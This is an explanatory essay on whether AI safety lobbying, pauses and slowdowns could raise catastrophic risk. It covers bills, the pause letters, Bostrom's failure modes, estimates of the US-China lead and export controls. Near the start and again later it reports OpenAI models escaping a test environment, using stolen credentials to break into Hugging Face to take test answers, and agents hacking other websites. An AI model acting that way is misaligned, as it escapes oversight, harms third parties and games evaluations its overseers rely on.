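# Could lobbying governments or slowing AI development make AI less safe?

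## What safety advocates ask of governments, and what would count as backfiring

AI safety advocacy is the effort to get governments to act against severe risks from artificial intelligence, through lobbying, public campaigning, election spending or protest. Its aims range from modest disclosure rules to a worldwide ban on the most capable systems. Some people who share the advocates' fears suspect that a badly written law, a slowdown that binds only the careful companies, or a noisy campaign that fails could leave the world in more danger than if the advocates had done nothing. Testing that suspicion requires knowing what the advocates want and what alternative to compare their efforts with.

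### What they fear, and why they turn to government

Most advocates fear loss of control, a state in which people can no longer correct or stop powerful AI systems. The worst outcome is human extinction, which the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* ranks as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Researchers inside the AI companies worry especially about misalignment combined with recursive self-improvement, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). A misaligned system has goals or behaviour that diverge from what its developers intended, and may show no sign of this until it has more autonomy. In recursive self-improvement, AI systems take over designing their successors, possibly faster with each generation. A flaw that nobody caught in one generation could then shape the next before anyone had time to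 find it.

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed a small-scale example of this. Two of its models had broken out of a closed test environment and used stolen credentials to get into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, where they took the answers to the test. Hugging Face contained the intrusion on its own.

Safety advocates turn to governments mainly because a company that slows down alone loses ground to rivals that don't. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies said in a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", that every company and country is under pressure not to slow unilaterally, and that the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. The blogger thezvi reproduces the statement in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. A government can hold all its companies to one rule and check that they obey. Some politicians also distrust the companies.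 In September 2026 the heads of the main American AI companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump, who favours "self-policing", but Senator Elizabeth Warren thinks technology billionaires cannot reliably police themselves, as AP reports in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026).

### From disclosure to prohibition

The mildest requests are for transparency. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, proposed that AI companies publish their safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems, according to *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). Such a rule would still let companies build what they like, as long as outsiders can see something of how they build it.

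In an audit, someone outside the company does the checking. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the US House of Representatives, combines independent audits with incident reporting and continuing safety assessments. It would apply to frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models of their time. The Secretary of Commerce could also suspend the development or use of a model after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk", as the law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026).

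The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, centres on that emergency power. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), companies would have to keep the ability to stop their systems and report serious incidents within 15 days, and the Department of Homeland Security could then order a slowdown or a shutdown. Defying an emergency order would cost up to $20 million a day. The duties would apply only to systems that took over $100 million of computing to train and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year.

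Licensing requires a developer to get permission before proceeding. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration*, a coalition text from March 2026, comes close to proposing this. For highly autonomous systems that people might not be able to control, it calls for a review before development starts, conducted by overseers with real authority to prohibit the work.

Besides licensing, some proposals are meant to slow the technology itself. A slowdown is anything that makes AI capabilities advance later than they otherwise would. A pause, or moratorium, is a slowdown that halts a defined kind of development for a time or until a condition is met. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez want to limit computing power by halting new AI data centres. They present this as a pause for the safety of humanity in *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, published by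 Sanders's office. Campaigners have gone further. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*, a protest called for 20 October 2026, had partners ranging from National Nurses United to the climate group Sunrise Movement. In December the group began a seven-figure campaign to halt all frontier development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told AP that a pause would give a slow-moving Congress time to write good law.

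*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), one of the most far-reaching proposals, contains draft treaty text that would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, possibly for decades.

"Pacing the Frontier" doesn't fit neatly into any of these steps. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the means of slowing down, but left open whether anyone should use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they did not want a pause. By September, industry leaders had become more supportive of slowing AI development. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier", and The New Indian Express' *Why tech leaders call for slower AI development worldwide* records support from Sam Altman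 of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI. Trump answered that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that casting doubt on AI could benefit China.

### The 2023 letter and the 2025 statement

The call for a halt changed considerably over two and a half years. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), the open letter that made the idea famous. Its signatories, who eventually numbered 31,810, asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify and that included all the key actors, and they asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not act quickly. The labs and independent experts were to spend the six months writing shared safety protocols.

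The labs did not pause as the letter asked. The letter also made more ordinary requests, including new regulators, tracking of large pools of computing power, audits and certification, liability for harm, and public money for safety research. A single campaign can therefore push for a pause and several other measures at once, and what a legislature eventually passes may not include the ones the campaigners cared about most.

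In October 2025 the same organisation, the Future of Life Institute, released a much shorter text. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stay until there is both broad scientific consensus that development will be safe and controllable and strong public buy-in. Over 70,000 people signed, including eight Nobel laureates by the institute's count. The signatories range politically from Steve Bannon to Susan Rice.

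One signatory, writing in Asia Times, stressed that the 2025 proposal called for a global ban, unlike the temporary pause proposed in 2023. The ban puts the burden of persuasion on developers, since it would last until they had convinced both scientists and the public. The 2023 pause would have ended after the agreed months unless someone argued for extending it.

Superintelligence is also harder to define than "more powerful than GPT-4," which used an existing system as the yardstick. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their September 2026 bill, defines it as a system that either matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or could easily be modified to, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause other advanced development until a new federal regulator has rules and a review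 process in place. The announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, adds that the United States would have to seek international agreements to the same end.

### Worse than what?

An action backfires if it leaves the risk of AI catastrophe higher than it would have been without the action. Nobody can observe that alternative, and it is easy to compare the risk with its earlier level instead. Suppose the risk is 20% when a law passes and 24% two years later because models have improved, but would have reached 27% without the law. The law has lowered the risk by three percentage points, even though the risk is higher than when the law passed.

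Some AI law might well pass even without safety advocates, because companies lobby and legislators react to events. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, for example, introduced the Kill Switch bill two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach. The baseline for judging whether advocacy backfired should therefore include the laws that would have passed without it.

Much advocacy probably has no effect on risk, which wastes effort but is not a backfire. A law can also leave risk unchanged. Broadband Breakfast points out that the Kill Switch bill applies to incidents outside structured testing, and to systems that companies offer to third parties. The breach that prompted the bill began inside a test and involved a model that OpenAI had never released. If the bill would not cover such a case, passing it would leave the risk from such cases unchanged. It would backfire only if passing it also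 did some other harm, for instance by making Congress feel that it had dealt with the problem, which policy researchers call crowding out.

A policy can make people safer from AI but worse off in other ways. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers when to develop superintelligence from the standpoint of people now alive, about 170,000 of whom die every day. Superintelligence might cure much of what kills them, so the best choice in his timing model is often a short delay or none. Someone who accepts that reasoning may oppose a long pause even while granting that it would lower the risk of catastrophe. They would not be claiming that the pause would backfire, because a policy backfires only if it increases existential risk. Bostrom says in the forum version of the paper that he set aside the question of which timing would minimise that risk.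 Harm to civil liberties or the economy also counts against a policy, but the policy backfires only if that harm makes an AI catastrophe more likely.

### An example with invented numbers

A law that advocates campaign for may make things worse if it passes. The campaign itself may also do harm, even if no law passes, through its effects on opponents, rival governments or the advocates' own reputation. People tend to argue about the law and overlook the campaign, and a simple calculation shows how much that can matter.

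Suppose the risk of catastrophe without advocacy is 20%. A campaign has a 30% chance of producing a law that cuts the risk to 15%, a 10% chance of producing a law that raises it to 26%, and a 60% chance of leaving the risk at 20%. The expected risk with the campaign is the average of these three risks, weighted by their chances.

| Result of the campaign | Chance | Risk, if losing does no harm | Risk, if losing does harm |
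|---|---|---|---|
| Helpful law | 30% | 15% | 15% |
| Harmful law | 10% | 26% | 26% |
| No law | 60% | 20% | 22% |
| Expected risk | | 19.1% | 20.3% |

If a lost campaign leaves the risk at 20%, the expected risk is 0.3 × 15 + 0.1 × 26 + 0.6 × 20 = 19.1%, so the campaign is a good bet despite the chance of a harmful law. If a lost campaign raises the risk to 22%, the expected risk becomes 20.3%, and the campaign is a bad bet even with the same assumptions about legislation.

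The break-even point is a risk of 21.5% after a defeat, so one and a half percentage points of damage are enough to cancel the campaign's expected benefit. The expected risk is less sensitive to the chance of a harmful law. If losing does no harm, that chance could rise from 10% to 25%, with the chance of "no law" falling by the same amount, before the expected risk got back to 20%. This difference comes from the weights given to each outcome, so a campaign that will probably lose should worry about the effects of losing, while one that is nearly sure to win should worry about the text of the bill.

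A campaign can be a good bet and still backfire in fact. In the first version of the example, the campaign has a one in ten chance of ending in a harmful law, even though the people running it judged the odds correctly.

### Fourteen ways to go wrong

Bostrom lists fourteen ways in which a pause, or the push for one, could have bad effects, apart from delaying the benefits of AI. Ten of them need some policy to be in force:

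- The pause comes too early, people decide that it was pointless, and they refuse a later one that would have helped.
- The call for a pause yields poorly designed rules, and box-ticking displaces real work on risk.
- Development carries on elsewhere, underground or among less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states. Economists call such movement leakage.
- An exemption for national security shifts AI work into the military, with less openness, more interest in destructive uses and perhaps less competent safety work.
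- Countries agree to pause and some of them cheat, or accusations of cheating lead to conflict.
- The pause brings on a recession and general pessimism, and people come to see the world as a fight over fixed resources.
- The world spends longer exposed to dangers, from existing AI and from other sources, that more advanced AI could have reduced.
- Enforcement requires a strong apparatus of control, and society drifts towards totalitarianism.
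- Chips and algorithms keep improving during the pause, which creates an overhang: unused capacity that makes for a sudden and riskier jump when the pause ends.
- A brief moratorium hardens into a permanent ban.

Only some of the ten are backfires in the strict sense of raising the risk of an AI catastrophe. A permanent ban forgoes the benefits of superintelligence, and a surveillance state is a disaster for liberty, but neither would necessarily raise that risk. A recession would raise it only if it led to conflict. Leakage, militarisation, cheating, overhang and a wasted willingness to pause affect the risk much more directly.

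Advocates can fairly reply that several of these describe a botched pause. The 2023 signatories asked for one that was verifiable and included all key actors, which would have left few places for the work to move to. But campaigners do not write the final text, and a legislature may adopt a pause without those conditions. The dispute is then about how likely a campaign for a well-designed pause is to produce a botched one.

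The danger also depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its technical lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no new regulator and ends automatically when a competitor catches up, though he thinks current leads are a few months. A moratorium by one government lasts longer but risks more of the failures on the list, including militarisation. An international prohibition without military exemptions might avoid militarisation, but it is more likely to become permanent. He also thinks a moratorium that results from a mass movement against AI is more likely to outlast its usefulness than one officials adopt for pragmatic reasons, so the way advocates campaign can affect the quality of the policy.

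The other four outcomes could occur even if governments adopt no policy. If governments ignore the calls and no catastrophe comes, the people who gave warning may lose credibility. The push for a pause may draw attention to AI's strategic importance and so intensify competition between states. Agitation may radicalise some people, even to violence, and polarise opinion so much that institutions can no longer pass careful safety policy. It may also lead AI companies and officials to unite in opposition, play down the risk and marginalise safety researchers.

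Advocates lose credibility only if their campaign is ignored, but a campaign that succeeds can still alarm a rival state or enrage an industry. If the two percentage points of extra risk in the example apply whether or not the campaign succeeds, the expected risk is 21.1%, higher than the 20.3% in the table.

The labs ignored the 2023 letter and no catastrophe followed, which is the situation Bostrom describes. Yet the 2025 statement asked for more and drew over twice as many signatures, which is slight evidence against a general collapse in advocates' credibility. But the signatures reveal little about legislators, who may still have discounted the warnings.

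Bostrom calls the ways of backfiring on his list "many and quite plausible", but he doesn't give their probabilities. He also grants that calls for a pause can do some good even when they fail. They might bring more money to AI safety research, as a more acceptable alternative to pausing, or prompt the world to prepare more seriously. If a failed campaign lowered the risk to 19%, the expected risk in the example would be 18.5%, which is lower than if losing had changed nothing.

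## Would slowing down let a less careful country build advanced AI first?

In Washington, the usual objection to slowing AI development is competition from China. In June 2026 David Sacks, formerly President Trump's AI czar, responded to a strong new Chinese model by saying that "we cannot afford to do things that slow our companies down", according to Geo News' *Inexpensive Chinese AI model is catching up with Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). People who fear an AI catastrophe have a related worry. Grace (2022), in *Let’s think about slowing down AI*, summarizes the blogger Scott Alexander's argument that campaigners would mostly slow the United States, and the world's survival would then depend on the competence of people elsewhere.

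Sacks is concerned with national advantage, which matters to him whether or not AI is dangerous. For a slowdown to raise the risk of catastrophe in the way Alexander describes, five things have to be true:

1. Slowing down costs the careful country its lead.
2. The rival does not slow down too.
3. The rival is less careful.
4. Whoever builds advanced AI first largely decides how safe the outcome is.
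5. Nothing done alongside the slowdown stops the rival from getting there first.

Each of these can be partly true, and the argument weakens accordingly.

### How long the American lead is

Every model at the frontier of AI since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI, a research group that combines many tests into one capabilities index. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen months.

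Estimates from 2026 mostly fall inside that range but disagree about the trend. The UK's AI Security Institute put China's best open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*. Its American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro, placed it about eight months behind and concluded that the gap was growing. But the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis finds a fairly steady gap, according to The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race*.

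Estimates of how far behind Chinese models are depend heavily on the test. Havard Tveit Ihle, a Norwegian defence researcher, found them four to six months behind on public tests, whose questions anyone can read, and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Chinese labs may be training their models to do well on the public tests, possibly without meaning to, according to Hindustan Times' *China is having another AI moment*. The kind of task matters too. In November 2026, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compared hacking ability alone and found that the best open-weight model, China's GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

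Some reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as almost completely closed, and Business Today (2026) gives the report's figure for March as 2.7%. A small difference in scores can still take months to make up, and the percentage varies a lot between tests. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June, Anthropic's Fable 5 scored about 17% higher on average, but the American model that GLM-5.2 matched was only about four months old.

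In late November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that the gap could reach nine months. Trump said in September that the lead was "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. The measurements better support a lead of four to ten months.

That is short compared with what many campaigners want. If Chinese developers kept going at full speed, the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter asked for would use up most of a seven-month lead. Running at half speed would use up the whole lead in fourteen months. The lead may also be worth more than its length suggests. In *On Kimi K3*, thezvi writes that Chinese models are fewer months behind than they used to be, but that more now happens in a month.

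### Would the follower slow down with the leader?

This arithmetic assumes that Chinese progress doesn't depend on American progress, but to some extent it does. One link is distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one. The White House says that Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, built its Kimi K3 model by distilling Anthropic's Fable. Some AI experts doubt this, according to Semafor's *It’s time to learn to live with open-source AI*, and China denies the general charge of copying. thezvi thinks distillation from Anthropic's models clearly helped but comes nowhere near fully explaining Kimi K3.

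Copying is another reason to expect followers to stay close to the leader. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, cite an argument that pushing the frontier forward is harder than catching up, partly because followers can learn from the leader's models. A steady lag of about seven months is consistent with this, but also with two countries making the same discoveries independently, one a little later than the other. The steady lag therefore can't show whether the follower is copying.

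Even a rival that depended heavily on copying would catch up during a pause, because the models it copies would still be available. Suppose it is seven months behind and can advance at full speed while copying, but only at half speed alone. If the frontrunner paused for a year, the rival would draw level after seven months and finish the year two and a half months ahead. A rival that didn't need to copy would finish five months ahead. Dependence on copying therefore limits how far ahead the rival can get, but does much less to protect the frontrunner's lead. It helps most when the frontrunner stops well short of the dangerous level, since the rival would then have to make the remaining progress by itself.

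Leakage works in the other direction, since a slowdown in the United States could send customers, researchers and money abroad. Something like this may have happened in June 2026. The Trump administration banned non-Americans from using Fable 5, and Anthropic responded by switching off access for everyone until the government lifted the ban at the end of the month. Some experts told Geo News that the ban and the delayed release of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 had increased global demand for GLM-5.2, which came out the day after the ban. Brian Tse, who runs the Beijing safety consultancy Concordia AI, said developers abroad increasingly saw a risk in relying only on American models.

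The episode is weak evidence about the effects of slowing development, though. GLM-5.2 cost about a sixth as much to run as the closed American models, so many customers might have switched anyway. They also changed only which models they used, and the work of building frontier models didn't move. Still, revenue from customers pays for the next model, and Z.ai's annualised sales reached $1 billion in July, according to Inc. Russia.

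### Would China slow down too?

Chinese leaders speak of AI risk more readily than Trump does. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. President Xi Jinping said on a visit to Washington in September 2026 that both countries had the capability and responsibility to keep AI "always under human control", according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. During the visit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits. Trump also told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and accused the Chinese of wanting to stop American progress.

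The talks continued in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). At a summit in Shenzhen, Trump and Xi agreed that humans should always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the competition for AI supremacy (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Udinmwen notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government has explained how the agreement will work. During the same visit to Asia, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*,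 2026).

None of these agreements limits how fast anyone builds AI. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* reports that Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". The two sides also haven't said what counts as an incident for the incident channel, or who will answer at each end. The exchange on testing may matter more in the long run, because two countries can't agree to hold back dangerous models until they share a way of recognising them.

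Chinese companies are not slowing down. Between April and August 2026, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI and Alibaba all released or previewed more capable models, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). Z.ai's founder promised to match Fable before the first quarter of 2027. The Chinese government's fears about AI might well make it want stronger models of its own rather than a slowdown. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned in September that hostile forces could use AI against China's political and ideological security, and pointed to the ability of American models to find software vulnerabilities.

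Grace is more hopeful about coordination. She points out that countries have held back valuable technologies without a treaty, including human cloning and the genetic modification of people. Chinese authorities imprisoned a man who used gene editing on babies. If advanced AI is likely to kill the people who build it, she argues, then every government has a selfish reason to avoid it, and spreading good information could achieve much of what an agreement would. This depends on governments believing the danger is high. AI also already offers large profits and military uses, which makes restraint harder than it was with cloning.

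She also noticed that if the United States would regulate AI were it not for China, as the usual argument claims, then China is in an excellent position to propose a mutual slowdown, because the United States would accept. By 2026 that argument no longer described American policy. Xi was calling for cooperation, though his reported remarks did not propose a slowdown, and Trump was refusing to slow down while the United States was ahead. China would very probably not slow down alone, but it is much less clear whether it would do so as part of a deal, because Trump has ruled out the offer that would test this.

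### Which country is more careful?

The best direct evidence that Chinese developers are less careful comes from a joint British and American test of Kimi K3. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with software exploits or offensive hacking, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The testers judged that it could attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone gave it access and told it to. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability, but the public versions have them on. Some of these safeguards are so strict that Fable switches users to a weaker model when they ask even a simple question about biology, Semafor found.

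Releasing the weights widens the difference, because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its guardrails, and the developer can't recall the copies. But Kimi K3 was much less capable than the models with better safeguards. On a test of turning known browser flaws into working attacks, it scored 32.2%, while the leading American models averaged 76.2%.

All this concerns misuse, but most safety advocates worry more about loss of control, and American companies' record on that is not reassuring. Besides the breach at Hugging Face, OpenAI acknowledged that its agents had hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that OpenAI disbanded its team for aligning superintelligence in 2024, after reportedly failing to give it the computing power it had promised. American companies publish more of their failures, so comparing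 known incidents could make them look worse than Chinese companies that disclose less.

Neither country has clearly stronger laws, either. Under Chinese rules that took effect in August 2023, a company must carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm before offering the public a generative AI service that could influence opinion. That is a stronger check before release than any American federal law imposes. But much of it concerns political content, and the rules don't cover systems that a developer keeps in-house, where a loss of control could begin. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, is closer to what safety advocates want. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Congress has passed nothing comparable. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026),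 the FRONTIER Act was still a bill in late November, and one of its two authors was rewriting it.

So American companies seem more careful about misuse, while neither country has shown that it could control a much more capable system. The race may also make American companies less careful. thezvi complains that whenever a strong Chinese model appears, some people use it to argue that American developers should drop their precautions. If they succeed, the United States would keep its lead by giving up the carefulness that was the reason for wanting it to lead.

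### Does the first builder decide the outcome?

Those who want the United States to win the race are usually concerned about power. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reconstruct their view as a claim about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. On this view, the first country to control AGI would gain a decisive strategic advantage, enough technological superiority to dominate the world. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have both said that a more democratic future depends on democracies reaching AGI before authoritarian states. The former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote that "the free world's very survival" would be at stake.

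Grace's main reply is that whoever builds advanced AI first may not control it. In an ordinary arms race, each side would be better off if neither armed, but a side that arms alone takes everything. With AI, she wrote in Time, "the winner may be advanced AI itself". She compares this to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could cross by stepping carefully, but one person thinks Bob might sprint, and reasons that he can at least sprint more carefully than Bob.

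In her 2022 essay she turned this into a small game. Two players each decide whether to build. Building costs 1 unit, and a player who builds alone takes 10 from the other, unless the technology destroys everything, in which case both lose 10. If *p* is the chance of destruction once anyone builds, a player can expect:

| | Rival does not build | Rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| Player does not build | 0 | −10 |
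| Player builds | 9 − 20*p* | −1 − 10*p* |

Grace works out the case where *p* is 50%. If the rival holds back, building yields −1 and holding back yields 0. If the rival builds, building yields −6 and holding back yields −10. Each player's best choice is therefore to do whatever the other does. When *p* is below 45%, building is always better and the game is a true arms race. When *p* is above 90%, building is never worth it. Between those values, two players should both hold back if they trust each other, but will both build if they don't.

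Grace stresses that her numbers are made up, and scoring extinction as no worse than losing the contest seems wrong. If extinction is scored at -100 instead of -10, building alone stops being worthwhile once the chance of destruction passes about 8%. But against a rival who is certain to build, building remains the better choice up to a 90% chance of destruction. This is because a second builder adds no danger in the game, so a player who holds back faces the same chance of extinction and also loses the contest.

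The conclusion therefore depends heavily on that assumption. Suppose the rival's project alone has a 20% chance of causing extinction. If extinction counts as a loss of 100, joining the race is a mistake if it raises that chance above 27%. Even if its rival is certain to go ahead, a country should stay out if it thinks its own racing adds 10 percentage points of risk, but should race if it thinks it adds 2.

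There are several reasons to think that racing adds a lot of risk. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum first argue that it leaves less time for research. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before the next arrives. The two also borrow a simple model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which AI is safe as long as its capability stays below the level people know how to handle. Tests can show when a developer's AI is about to exceed that level, but this helps only if the developer can stop. A race removes that ability, and so wastes much of the safety research meant to make racing acceptable.

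They also argue that solving misalignment would leave other dangers. A group in control of an obedient AGI could use it to seize power. A country that expected to lose could start a war to prevent it. Institutions might break down under rapid disruption, or people might gradually hand control to AI systems because their competitors were doing so. Dealing with these dangers requires laws, negotiations and changes in custom, which can't be sped up to match the technology. Not all of these dangers involve losing control of AI, but several would be catastrophes that a careful programmer in the winning country could do little to prevent.

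They also question whether building advanced AI first would let a country dominate its rivals. They suggest that AI twice as advanced as a rival's might, but that AI a few months ahead might not. A rival that feared domination could also steal the leading model or attack the data centre that runs it. If they are right, a lead of four to ten months is worth less than either side supposes, and a country would lose less by giving up some of it.

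They illustrate the case for racing with a prisoner's dilemma. Each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both race and 0 if only the other side races. After adding the risks above, they cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. This makes cooperation more attractive, but each side still does better by racing, whatever the other does, because 1 is more than 0. Their conclusion rests instead on the claims that the prize is doubtful and that one country can influence whether the other races, through cooperation and perhaps deterrence. They leave open whether a country should race against an opponent that is certain to race.

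Many people resist the idea that AI isn't an arms race, because the companies are plainly racing. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, asks them to imagine cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their gates before their enemies can. Each horse may contain treasure or hostile soldiers. The analogy shows that rivals can race without their interests compelling them to, so the fact that they are racing doesn't prove that talking to them is pointless. It adds no evidence about whether advanced AI would benefit or harm those who build it, which is what the two sides disagree about.

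Advocates of keeping the lead have good replies. Grace reports that her friends argue that if there is some chance of surviving, and the other side will build anyway, even a small difference in whose values prevail could matter enormously. When she suggested that a careful country could put its effort into safety research, which would also help the rival, they answered that the rival might not use the research.

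Grace modeled this question in a spreadsheet. In one example, AGI built without safety work has a 7% chance of causing doom and a further 7% chance of locking the world into a mediocre future. The rival spends everything on capabilities. If the careful side spends everything on safety, its chance of being first falls from 50% to zero, but half of its safety work benefits the rival. The careful side still does best by spending everything on safety, because bringing the likely winner halfway to full safety is worth more than a chance of winning with no safety work. The result could easily be different if Chinese developers would use only a tenth of American safety research, and nobody has measured the share they would actually use.

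Another reply is that it may be wiser to stay ahead now and use the lead to slow down later, when a few extra months of work would improve safety most. Safety researchers learn most from the most capable models, and future models may do much of the research themselves. This is probably the best argument for not slowing down yet, and many safety advocates could accept it. But it works only if someone is willing to give up some of the lead when the time comes. Trump has said that he means to keep the lead, and the companies' employees have said that no company can easily slow down alone.

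Bessent calls the lead of American labs the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers already use. Better models probably help defenders find weaknesses before attackers do, but defenders don't always need the best model available. Hugging Face, for example, fended off OpenAI's models with the help of open-weight ones.

The order of arrival matters a great deal if the danger is that an authoritarian state will dominate the world, but a careless developer may still lose control of its AI even if it arrives second. Suppose a careless Chinese developer would reach the dangerous level in 2029. An American developer that got there safely in 2028 would remove that danger only if it used the intervening year to build defences, share its methods or persuade the other side to stop. If the American developer slowed down and arrived in 2030, the Chinese one would still arrive in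 2029, or later if it depended on American models. An American slowdown would therefore raise the risk of an accident mainly by giving up whatever protection arriving first would have provided.

### Slowing the rival as well

A country that wants to slow down without losing its lead can try to slow its rival too. Training and running frontier models takes huge numbers of advanced chips. American companies such as Nvidia design the best ones, and the US government can refuse to license their sale to China. The United States and its allies also restrict the machines that make such chips. Those who want to win the race favour these export controls to extend the lead, but the controls could also allow a slowdown. If they held back Chinese developers by a third, American developers could slow down by a third and stay just as far ahead.

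That would require the controls to last as long as the slowdown, and recent policy has been erratic. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, the Trump administration agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records that Lau and colleagues describe. None of those chips had shipped by then, and Nvidia later said it had halted H200 shipments to China.

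In November the policy tightened again. American officials suspected that a woman with whom Huang had a relationship was a Chinese intelligence asset, and the scandal increased the pressure for tighter controls. On 16 November the Commerce Department acted against a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres, a clear example of leakage. A week later it blacklisted seven South-East Asian companies, including one it had investigated for suspected smuggling. Leaders of both parties in the House want to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One candidate, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China. Lobbying had loosened the controls and a scandal then tightened them, which gives little confidence that they would last through a slowdown of several years.

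Critics object that export controls speed up the Chinese progress they are meant to delay. They argue that Chinese developers who can't buy from Nvidia will buy from Chinese chipmakers, who will use the revenue to improve. Eventually China will have its own supply, and the United States will lose its leverage. There are signs of this. Z.ai has finished a data centre with at least 10,000 Chinese-made chips, and Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s because they were trying to build their own chip industry.

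The same fact can support the opposite conclusion. If Chinese companies order few American chips even when they may buy them, then selling more freely won't keep them dependent, and China will pursue self-sufficiency either way. Earlier controls may have set it on that course, but removing them now wouldn't undo it. Bessent thinks Chinese chips are probably many years behind. Z.ai's 10,000 chips amount to about 1% of the number Washington had approved for sale by May. On this evidence, controls do slow China for some years, but they leave the US with less influence afterwards.

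They can also make a negotiated slowdown harder. After the November rule, China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures, and Beijing could again restrict exports of critical minerals, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. Yet Trump and Xi met three days after the rule and promised more cooperation on AI, so neither policy has ruled out the other so far.

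Chip controls do nothing to stop the theft of AI models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum put leading AI companies at level two or three on a five-level security scale, on which only level five would keep out a determined state. If China could steal the best American model, the US would have little lead to lose by slowing down, but it also couldn't rely on a lead to give it time for safety work. Better security is one of the few measures that both opponents and supporters of a slowdown have reason to want.

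### Three test cases

Invented numbers make it easier to see how much these conditions matter. Suppose that whoever builds advanced AI first determines the whole risk. The risk is 15% if the careful country is first, 10% if it is first after slowing down and using the time well, and 25% if the careless rival is first. The first row of the table shows what opponents of a slowdown fear, and each other row changes one condition.

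| Situation | Chance that the rival is first, without and with a slowdown | Risk without a slowdown | Risk with a slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead, careless and independent rival | 10%, 60% | 16% | 19% |
| Large lead | 2%, 10% | 15.2% | 11.5% |
| Equal care on both sides | 10%, 60% | 15% | 13% |
| Rival dependent on the frontrunner | 10%, 20% | 16% | 13% |

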